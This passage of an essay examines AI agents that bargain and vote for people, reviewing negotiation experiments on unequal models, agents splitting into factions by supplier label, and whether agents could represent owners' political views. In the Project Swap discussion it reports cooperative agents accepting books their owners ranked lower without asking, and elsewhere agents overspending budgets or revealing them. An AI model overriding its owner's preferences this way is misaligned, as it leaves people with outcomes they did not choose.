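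The rich are usually a minority, and even the owner of the best agent has only one vote, so the poor could still pass a tax or limit what agents may do. But they would first have to realize that they were losing.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which stronger agents got better deals and the people with weaker agents seemed not to notice. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco, gave each a budget of $100, and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers on the office messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals were carried out with real goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

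Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the one whose results counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, which also ran the agents in the Stanford class legislature. Participants did not know that the models differed.

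In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals on average. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for one employee's broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Opus also seemed more likely to sell any given item, but that difference was not statistically significant.

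People rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those they got with Haiku.

The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence that people didn't notice. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it is also about what one would expect if 60 percent of people preferred the better agent's results. However, the participants saw their results from all four markets before they answered. Ordinary customers would not have that comparison, so someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 will probably never learn that another agent could have got $65.

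This is a problem for pluralists such as Truman, who expected people with a common interest to organize when somebody threatened it. People cannot organize against a loss they don't know about. Agents could help by comparing their owners' results, though a weak agent might be bad at this too.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

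Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled follow-up in which employees in six offices traded books through agents. Each agent learned its owner's tastes from a five-minute chat. The researchers reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Instructions did have some effect in the follow-up. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This was generous, but a loyal agent should probably ask its owner first.

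### Other negotiations between unequal models

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over the prices of real cars, houses and electronic devices. Compared with sales in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, played both sides, a weak model selling to DeepSeek-R1 received about 9.5 percent less on average, and a weak model buying from it paid roughly 2 percent more. Larger models in the same family also got better prices, both as buyers and as sellers.

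Weak models also made more outright mistakes. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its owner's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending happened mostly when the budget was low, so it would most often affect the people least able to afford it.

But agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. A rich person with a careless agent could lose some of the advantage of being rich.

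All these models are old. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer ones from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer who knew more about demand. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases. The middle tier did so in 0.6 percent, and the best models never did. A moderately good agent may be enough to avoid the worst deals.

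The link between ability and each side's share of the gains was less simple. As buyers facing the same seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won 37.9 percent of the gains and the weaker GPT-5-mini won 35.2 percent. But when models from different companies met, a model's supplier predicted its share more reliably than its ability did. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

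The instructions about patience mattered even more, accounting for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the gains were divided. Being able to wait is one of the main advantages of being rich, since someone who owes rent on Friday may have to take a bad offer on Thursday. That person can have an agent bargain as if they had a month, at no cost, but they still have to pay the rent on Friday if the other side refuses to give in.

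Greater ability doesn't always bring a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it accurately but did not reliably get better terms, and the opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. Capable models also differ widely in their results. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 72.6 percent of the gains as a seller when it reached a deal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 24.3 percent as a buyer.

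Nearly all these experiments involve one buyer and one seller. The instructors in *Training AI to Govern for Us* suspect that unequal agents would cause larger disparities in politics. This seems likely where people must find partners. Among the three citizens dividing 100 units, one with a slightly slower agent could lose their whole share instead of 2 percent of it.

### Who has the better agents now

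*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of inequality: whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. The first gap is narrowing quickly in rich countries, now that Muse is mostly free and dots cost $20 a month.

The other two gaps are harder to close. OpenAI's $500-a-month plan costs $6,000 a year, which is 20 percent of a $30,000 income but 2 percent of a $300,000 income. Paying more increases how much an agent can do and how many tasks its owner can give it at once.

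Sharp and colleagues point out that adding agents quickly becomes less useful when they are all alike, while a varied team can outperform a single better model. A rich person could pay for such a team, and would also find it easier to buy access to private databases and other tools.

Some buyers may be unable to get the best agents at any price. Sharp and colleagues warn that governments could allow companies to export only weaker versions, as they already restrict exports of advanced chips. That would divide people between countries rather than within them, but companies and wealthy people with offices abroad might get around the restrictions.

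Sharp and colleagues list the use of personal agents by income among the data researchers still need to collect. Older figures on chatbots suggest a gap by education, and education tends to follow income. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of adults who had not gone beyond high school. Those figures predate Muse and dots, and a free agent that people can instruct in ordinary language may spread more evenly.

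### The case that the gap will close

Krier expects the price of agents to fall towards zero, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. The poor could then gain more than the rich, who already have lawyers and accountants. Even an ordinary agent that fills in forms and finds unclaimed benefits would be a large improvement for someone who has never had either.

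Until prices fall that far, Krier would have governments or charities pay for a basic agent, as governments pay for public defenders. One version resembles Sweden's school vouchers, giving people public money to spend at a provider of their choice. He would subsidize help with voting, health care and legal rights generously, but not arguments over parking spaces. Alternatively, everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so officials would not have to decide whose needs were essential.

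Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea called universal basic agency. On this view, every citizen needs an agent to pursue their own aims, whatever those are, so a just society should guarantee one. The agent would have to be good enough to use effectively, though other people could still have better ones. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether a government should run its own agent or subsidize private ones, and warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition.

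A government-supplied agent also poses a political danger, because Madison's majority faction would control the government and so have some influence over the agents that a minority relied on to resist it. Vouchers reduce this danger but do not remove it, since the government could still decide which providers qualify.

### Relative advantage

An agent's success in a bargain depends on the agent it faces, while a cheap phone works just as well when somebody else has an expensive one. Lawyers are therefore a closer comparison than phones, since a good lawyer is worth less when the other side hires a better one.

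Whether general progress closes the gap depends on how agents improve. Suppose two people bargain over a $300 gain and split it in proportion to their agents' skill.

| | Poor person's agent | Rich person's agent | Poor person's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 1 | 2 | $100 |
| Both agents become 100 times better | 100 | 200 | $100 |
| Both agents improve by 99 points | 100 | 101 | $149 |

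The poor person gains nothing when both agents improve in the same proportion, but gets almost half of the money when both improve by the same amount. Real bargaining may not follow this formula, and nobody knows which row is more realistic.

In some bargains, too, extra skill stops helping beyond a certain point, just as two good tic-tac-toe players always draw, however clever one of them is. Haggling over a used car with a known value may be a little like this. Finding 51 allies in a country before anyone else does is more like a race, where extra skill still helps. Public agents could therefore make shopping fair long before they made politics fair.

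Better agents can also increase the total. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the best models captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay, and the weakest captured 91 percent. If progress doubled the $300 in the example to $600, the poor person would receive $200 instead of $100 with the same one-third share. This is a good reason not to worry much about unequal agents in commerce, but it is less reassuring when a majority divides a fixed sum, which better agents cannot increase.

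Another remedy is to give agents credentials that show how capable they are, so that people can choose to deal only with those whose agents are as capable as their own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions this proposal but expresses doubt that any solution will come easily. The proposal could work for selling a bike, but poor citizens cannot set a tax rate by bargaining only with each other, since the rich also vote on it.

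The same paper adds that agents could reduce an existing inequality, the power online platforms have over their users. That benefit depends on who supplies the agents, because some suppliers are themselves platforms.

### The supplier as a cleavage

If most people use agents from a few companies, the agents could divide by company much as people divide by language or region. Agents built on the same model may have the same political leanings and make the same mistakes. They may also predict each other more easily, since each can work out what it would do in the other's place.

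Testing one agent at a time may not reveal what a large group of them will do. Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents that ran on the same model. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list, and both earned points if their choices matched. They remembered only their own recent rounds, yet the whole population eventually settled on a single name. Some names won far more often than others, even when agents showed no preference between them in the first round. The bias developed as the agents built up different memories of their encounters.

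A name is harmless, but agents could settle on other conventions in the same way, such as how large a first offer should be or which groups make reliable partners. Agents from different suppliers might then adopt different conventions and have trouble dealing with each other. The study also found that a small group of agents that never changed their choice could move everyone else to a new name, which might be useful to someone rich enough to run many agents.

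*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents split by supplier. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, running on models from up to five families, had to elect a leader or vote members out one by one. Each group succeeded or failed together, so no agent had a reason to favor its own family. In every round, each agent voted and messaged two others, and the researchers traced who followed whose votes.

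When labels showed which family each agent belonged to, the agents split into factions by family in all 12 versions of the experiment. They still split by label when the researchers shuffled the labels so that many agents had the wrong one, and they even formed factions around arbitrary colors. They did not form factions in any of the versions without labels. Visible labels also lowered the success rate from 96 to 81 percent.

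Madison would not have been surprised that trivial distinctions were enough to divide the agents. The results suggest that agents responded to the label and not to any real similarity between copies. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the operator keeps a record of them. This would be harder in a society of personal agents, because an email address or writing style might reveal the supplier.

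However, these agents gave up nothing by favoring a group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that a group label alone had little effect once an agent could keep the points for itself. Agents then followed the behavior they had seen in their own group, favoring whichever group its members had favored. Stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record than to the group's when the two conflicted.

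Chen's results are probably the better guide to politics, where favoring someone usually means giving something up. They are fairly reassuring about supplier labels, but they also show how a division could reinforce itself. If one company's agents gave each other slightly better terms by default, new agents would see and copy this, and agents from other companies might respond in kind. A public record of each agent's own behavior could interrupt the process.

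*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured whether five newer models acted with consideration for other AI systems, for example by helping one that expressed distress. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more consideration for models from their own family. Opus was also more considerate towards larger models. If that preference for larger models carried over to bargaining, people with larger and more expensive agents would get kinder treatment as well as better representation. But the study measured only how models treat each other, and an agent could be kind to another agent while bargaining hard against that agent's owner.

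A division by supplier might not harm minorities. If each company had rich and poor customers of every religion, this new cleavage would cut across the old ones, and pluralists might welcome it. It would do more harm if the poor used free agents from one company while the rich paid for another's. Shahidi and colleagues expect much to depend on whether agents work across platforms or only within their own. In the second case, each company's customers would find allies mostly among themselves.

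Krier thinks competition will prevent most of these problems, since people can switch suppliers easily and will abandon agents that serve them badly. Easy switching would also stop the choice of supplier from becoming a lasting division. But an agent that has learned its owner's tastes over several years is harder to replace, and many participants in Project Deal did not seem to know which agent had served them badly. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring how far free and premium agents differ on standard tasks. If independent testers did this for negotiations and published the results by supplier, as they do with car crash tests, customers would at least know when to switch.

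## Would detailed representation add political dimensions?

Even a perfect agent can do little with its owner's opinions if politics offers few choices. Ten yes-or-no issues allow 1,024 combinations of opinions, and a two-party election offers two of them. Someone who wants higher taxes, less immigration and legal marijuana may have to give up one to get the others. An agent that voted on each issue separately would not have to accept a party's whole list, and its owner might find allies in every party.

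Pluralists would welcome more political dimensions, because cross-cutting divisions protect minorities. Whether AI agents would help depends on how many of these divisions parties now hide, and on whether the agents would represent them accurately.

### Counting dimensions

Political dimensionality is the number of independent lines of disagreement needed to describe a society's political opinions. If everyone who wants higher taxes also wants more immigration, and everyone else wants neither, a single line from left to right describes everyone's views. Two lines are needed if knowing people's views on taxes doesn't help predict their views on immigration.

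Researchers estimate the number of political dimensions from votes or survey answers. A computer model assigns each person a position and each proposal a line dividing likely supporters from likely opponents, then adjusts both to match the votes or answers as closely as possible. Adding dimensions nearly always improves the match, even when the model is only fitting chance patterns. In *The Structure of Political Choices*, Marble and Tyler (2021) therefore hid a tenth of the answers from the model and tested how well it predicted them. Adding a dimension improves these predictions if the dimension is real, but can make them worse if it is spurious.

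In 1997 the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal reported that, across the history of Congress, dimensions beyond the second did little to explain how members voted. The second dimension mattered most in the mid-twentieth century, when civil rights divided northern Democrats from southern ones. Marble and Tyler found that one dimension correctly predicted nearly 90 percent of the votes hidden from the model in the Senate of 2005 to 2007, about 20 percentage points more than a model that ignored who was voting. In a 2012 survey of the public, one dimension correctly predicted about 69 percent of answers, a gain of only 7 points. Adding more dimensions did not improve the predictions in either case.

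By this test, the public does not have more dimensions than the Senate, but its opinions are much harder to predict. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most Americans' opinions are only weakly connected. He called this connection constraint, which he defined as "the success we would have in predicting" a person's other attitudes from one we already know. Weak constraint does not necessarily mean more dimensions. A fiscal conservative who supports generous unemployment benefits because he once lost his job is less constrained than other conservatives, but his experience does not create a dimension that everyone shares.

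In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan estimated how much of public opinion is personal in this way, using a survey that asked Americans the same questions in January and February 2014. A single left-right dimension accounted for about one-seventh of the variation in answers. Stable views that people's other opinions did not predict accounted for three-sevenths, and unstable answers for the remaining three-sevenths. Views on marijuana and immigration were fairly stable but almost impossible to predict from the rest. Adding a second dimension raised the share that ideology explained from 14 to 24 percent, so the two studies differ on whether a second dimension is useful, though both found that most of what people think lies outside the first.

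The answer also varies by place. *Issues and Dimensions* (Rovny and Marks, 2016) concludes that one dimension is sometimes enough to describe opinion within a country, but that comparing democracies takes two or more. *Unfolding GAL-TAN* reviews research finding that in Western Europe, economic and cultural opinions are only weakly correlated, and views on immigration differ from views on older cultural questions.

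The unpredictable opinions matter to Madison's argument even if they don't form a shared dimension, because two people who disagree about taxes can still be allies on marijuana, whatever their reasons.

### How parties bundle issues

Politicians' opinions follow a single dimension much more closely than the public's do. When Lauderdale and colleagues compared answers to the same questions, one dimension accounted for 55 percent of the variation among state legislators and 15 percent among citizens. Party discipline cannot fully explain the difference, because the legislators were answering a survey rather than voting. The selection of bills that reach a vote cannot fully explain it either, because Marble and Tyler found the public hard to predict even on bills that Congress had voted on. Parties probably produce much of the difference earlier, when they choose candidates and teach supporters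 which positions go together.

Institutions show fewer divisions than citizens have. Stoll (2004), in *Social Cleavages, Political Institutions and Party Systems*, distinguishes the conflicts latent in a society from those that divide its parties. In a study mainly of Western European democracies, social features such as ethnic diversity were only weakly related to the number of parties, but strongly related to which issues dominated politics. Parties seem to select from conflicts that already exist in a society, so a different way of selecting could bring more of them into politics.

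Marble and Tyler note that similar models of Netflix ratings can use 30 or 60 dimensions before their predictions get worse. People may have more complicated tastes in films than in policies, but it surely also matters that nobody sorts films into two competing lists the way parties sort policies.

### Why a central policy can lose

More dimensions could also make decisions less stable. When people disagree on only one dimension and prefer policies closer to their own position, the middle voter's choice beats every alternative in a majority vote. If three council members want to spend $30,000, $50,000 and $90,000 on parks, no majority prefers another amount to $50,000.

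With a second issue, there is usually no such safe choice. Suppose Ines wants to spend $30,000 each on parks and roads. Karl wants $90,000 for parks and $30,000 for roads, and Dora wants the reverse. Each member judges a budget by its distance from the one they want, on a graph with parks on one axis and roads on the other. The council starts with $50,000 for each, the average of the three members' wishes.

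| Parks and roads ($ thousands) | Distance from Ines | Distance from Karl | Distance from Dora | Who prefers it to the budget above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50 and 50 | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | – |
| 60 and 60 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 | Karl and Dora |
| 60 and 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 67.1 | Ines and Karl |
| 9 and 50 | 29.0 | 83.4 | 45.2 | Ines and Dora |

After three majority votes, the council has a budget that all three members like less than the one they started with.

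The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that one voter's favorite policy can generally survive every challenge only if the other voters pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. The five voters placed like the dots on a die meet this condition, which is why the middle voter's favorite policy always won. If one corner voter moves slightly off the diagonal, some majority will prefer a different policy.

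McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that with several dimensions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. As McKelvey noted, whoever designs the agenda can even reach policies that everyone would agree to replace, as happened to the council.

The theorem shows that such a path exists, but people may refuse to follow it. Dora would hesitate to vote for the second budget if she saw that Ines and Karl would then abandon her. Feld, Grofman and Miller also showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move decisions towards the center of opinion than away from it. The smaller the "yolk," the harder it is for the person who sets the agenda to steer the result. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side.

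The yolk is large among three council members but usually small among millions of citizens with scattered opinions. Agents voting directly for millions of people could therefore reach steadier decisions than three party leaders bargaining over the same issues. This advantage would disappear if the agents combined into a few disciplined blocs.

*Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle 1979) examines another way to stop the cycling, which is to vote on one issue at a time. The council's middle choice is $30,000 for parks and $30,000 for roads, so Ines gets exactly what she wants. But Karl and Dora would both prefer $60,000 for each. If they can bind themselves to vote for that budget, separate votes will not stop them.

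### The case that agents would reveal more

AI Frontiers makes the optimistic case that if agents could vote on their owners' behalf, a ballot could have hundreds of items, each with a detailed menu of options. Today, a few issues tend to decide elections, and ballot measures offer only yes or no, so a popular idea can fail because of bad wording and not get another chance for years.

Detailed representation might bring up disagreements that parties avoid because they would split their own supporters. Suppose 60 percent of each party's voters want legal marijuana. Neither party gains an obvious advantage by raising the issue, but a separate vote would settle it. Estimates from the 2014 survey suggest that detailed representation could reveal a lot, since stable personal views accounted for about three times as much of the variation as the left-right dimension did.

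AI Frontiers also hopes that better representation would make policies more stable. McKelvey's theorem gives reason to doubt this, although the yolk of a large electorate is small, which favors stability. Pluralists who accept Miller's argument need not mind some instability, because it gives losers another chance to win.

### How well agents capture their owners' views

All of this depends on whether agents can identify where their owners disagree with their party. Anthis and colleagues cite an early success, a 2024 study in which Gudiño and colleagues used language models to predict Brazilians' choices among policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. The models did better than a rule that assumed people support whatever their side's candidate proposed. The models are now long out of date, but this was the right comparison, because the rule fails where people disagree with their side's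 candidate, and party bundles hide those disagreements.

*Training AI to Govern for Us* reports a test held a week before the Stanford class legislature. Students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why. In class, each student then talked to an agent about their views, and the agent predicted the ten votes. The agents were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for coin flips, and two of the thirty got all ten right. If every agent had an independent 62 percent chance of predicting each vote correctly, about one class in 38 would have two or more perfect scores, so those two students had probably found better methods.

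One of them answered only a handful of questions but had the agent challenge his reasons. The other noticed after about twenty questions that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered. She told it to ask ten questions it expected her to find hard, and it asked about guns and health care. Her method seems especially useful for finding hidden dimensions, because it directs the agent to the opinions it cannot yet predict.

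Giving a model more information about a person does not always help much. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins," models of particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for models given only 14 demographic facts.

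An earlier test of the same kind of twins reported 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent of the consistency people showed when they answered twice. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because random answers scored 62.9 percent on the same type of measure in the new studies. The twins in those studies scored 74.8 percent, and models given only demographic facts scored 74.6 percent. But most of the 500 questions were about personality, reasoning and economic choices, so an agent that had asked about politics might do better on political questions.

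*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents deliberate for their owners. An agent interviews its owner, keeps notes, and joins discussions when it judges that it has enough information. If the owner sends it to a particular discussion, it first asks the owner about that topic. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions they wrote after an interview on the topic (0.649), on a measure where 1 means practically the same content. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from agents working alone began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the Stanford result that good questions matter more than a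 large number of answers.

The choice of questions can also distort how an agent represents someone. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. An agent that asks about only one of these conflicting concerns will make the parent's views seem simpler than they are.

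### Simulated publics with too few dimensions

When agents have to guess a person's opinions, they tend to guess that those opinions fit together. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested this with data on 14,000 people from a European survey in 28 countries. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, received each person's country, circumstances and personal values, then answered 15 questions about politics, trust, religion and other subjects.

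Suchecki and Florès measured the variety of the answers with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of answers. With two questions whose answers have a correlation of r, the ratio is 2 / (1 + r²). It is 2 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when one answer completely determines the other. In the earlier society with groups of 40, 10, 10 and 40, class and religion have a correlation of 0.6, so the ratio is about 1.5.

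For the 15 survey questions, the real people scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. The models relied heavily on whichever personal value sounded most like the question. For example, concern for nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for the climate, compared with 25 percent in the human answers. The models also overstated people's interest in politics. About 20 percent of the real people were not at all interested, but only 0.1 percent of the simulated ones were.

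Newer models may have the same problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the demographic profiles, party and ideology of Americans from three surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model in the test, did worst, though it answered all the questions for each person at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

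The usual remedies are to make the model's choices more random, tell it to avoid stereotypes, or add a life story. These weaken the correlations mostly by making each simulated person's answers less reliable. Real people switched sides on an issue 8 percent of the time when asked again ten days later, whereas one model with these remedies switched 15 to 18 percent of the time.

Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person stable departures from the party line, with more departures for people who follow politics less. But they chose these departures at random. This makes the simulated group more realistic as a whole, but it doesn't help the model predict any particular person's views, so it is no use to a citizen who wants an agent to vote on their behalf.

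A personal agent would know much more than a few facts about its owner and would not have to guess the owner's views on issues they had discussed. But on a ballot with hundreds of items, it would have to guess the owner's views on most of the items. Its guesses might also follow the model's own opinions, which *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found to be about as consistent as those of strong partisans. An owner with an unusual mix of views would then seem more like a typical Democrat or Republican.

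### How choices could shrink again

Accurate agents would still vote on proposals written by others. A legislature can combine a popular school program with an unpopular tax. Some bundling is necessary in a budget, because the spending approved in separate votes on hundreds of items could easily exceed the taxes that voters had approved. Whoever bundles the proposals would have much of the power that party leaders have now.

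Alliances also reduce the number of dimensions. In the earlier example, 75 agents backed both the tax and the school funding and 25 opposed both, so the votes had only one dimension even though the owners' opinions on the two issues were unrelated. Such a binding pact would work like a party, with stricter discipline than most parties have achieved. Detailed ballots could make these pacts easier to build, because more issues give agents more chances to trade.

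Efforts to find agreement can have a similar effect. Habermolt reduces each discussion to one statement, which the agents choose by ranking everyone's proposals. Low and Duys acknowledge that this tends to produce bland statements that nobody objects to. Owners can correct what their agents have said, but getting them to come back and do so proved at least as hard as representing them.

### What would show that dimensionality had risen

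A higher participation ratio would not be enough to show that detailed representation adds political dimensions, because random mistakes also raise the ratio. Suppose a society has 50 Catholic workers who disagree with 50 Protestant owners on both the tax and the schools. The ratio for their opinions is 1, the lowest possible. If their agents get a quarter of the votes wrong at random, it rises to about 1.9. If the agents are right only 62 percent of the time, as in the Stanford test, it is almost exactly 2, as it would be in a perfectly cross-cutting society.

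Researchers should therefore keep the proposals the same and compare agents' votes with party legislators' votes, the owners' private opinions, and the owners' answers when asked again a few weeks later. If the ratio were higher for the agents' votes than for the legislators' votes, but no higher than for the owners' stable opinions, the new variety would probably be real. Predicting withheld votes, as Marble and Tyler did, would then show whether the added disagreements reflected shared dimensions or personal views.

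The most direct test would be to count how often agents vote as their owners want, using only issues on which the owners disagree with their own party. An agent that always followed the party line could match a loyal partisan's views on 80 percent of issues and still get the other 20 percent wrong, which are the ones that could create new alliances.
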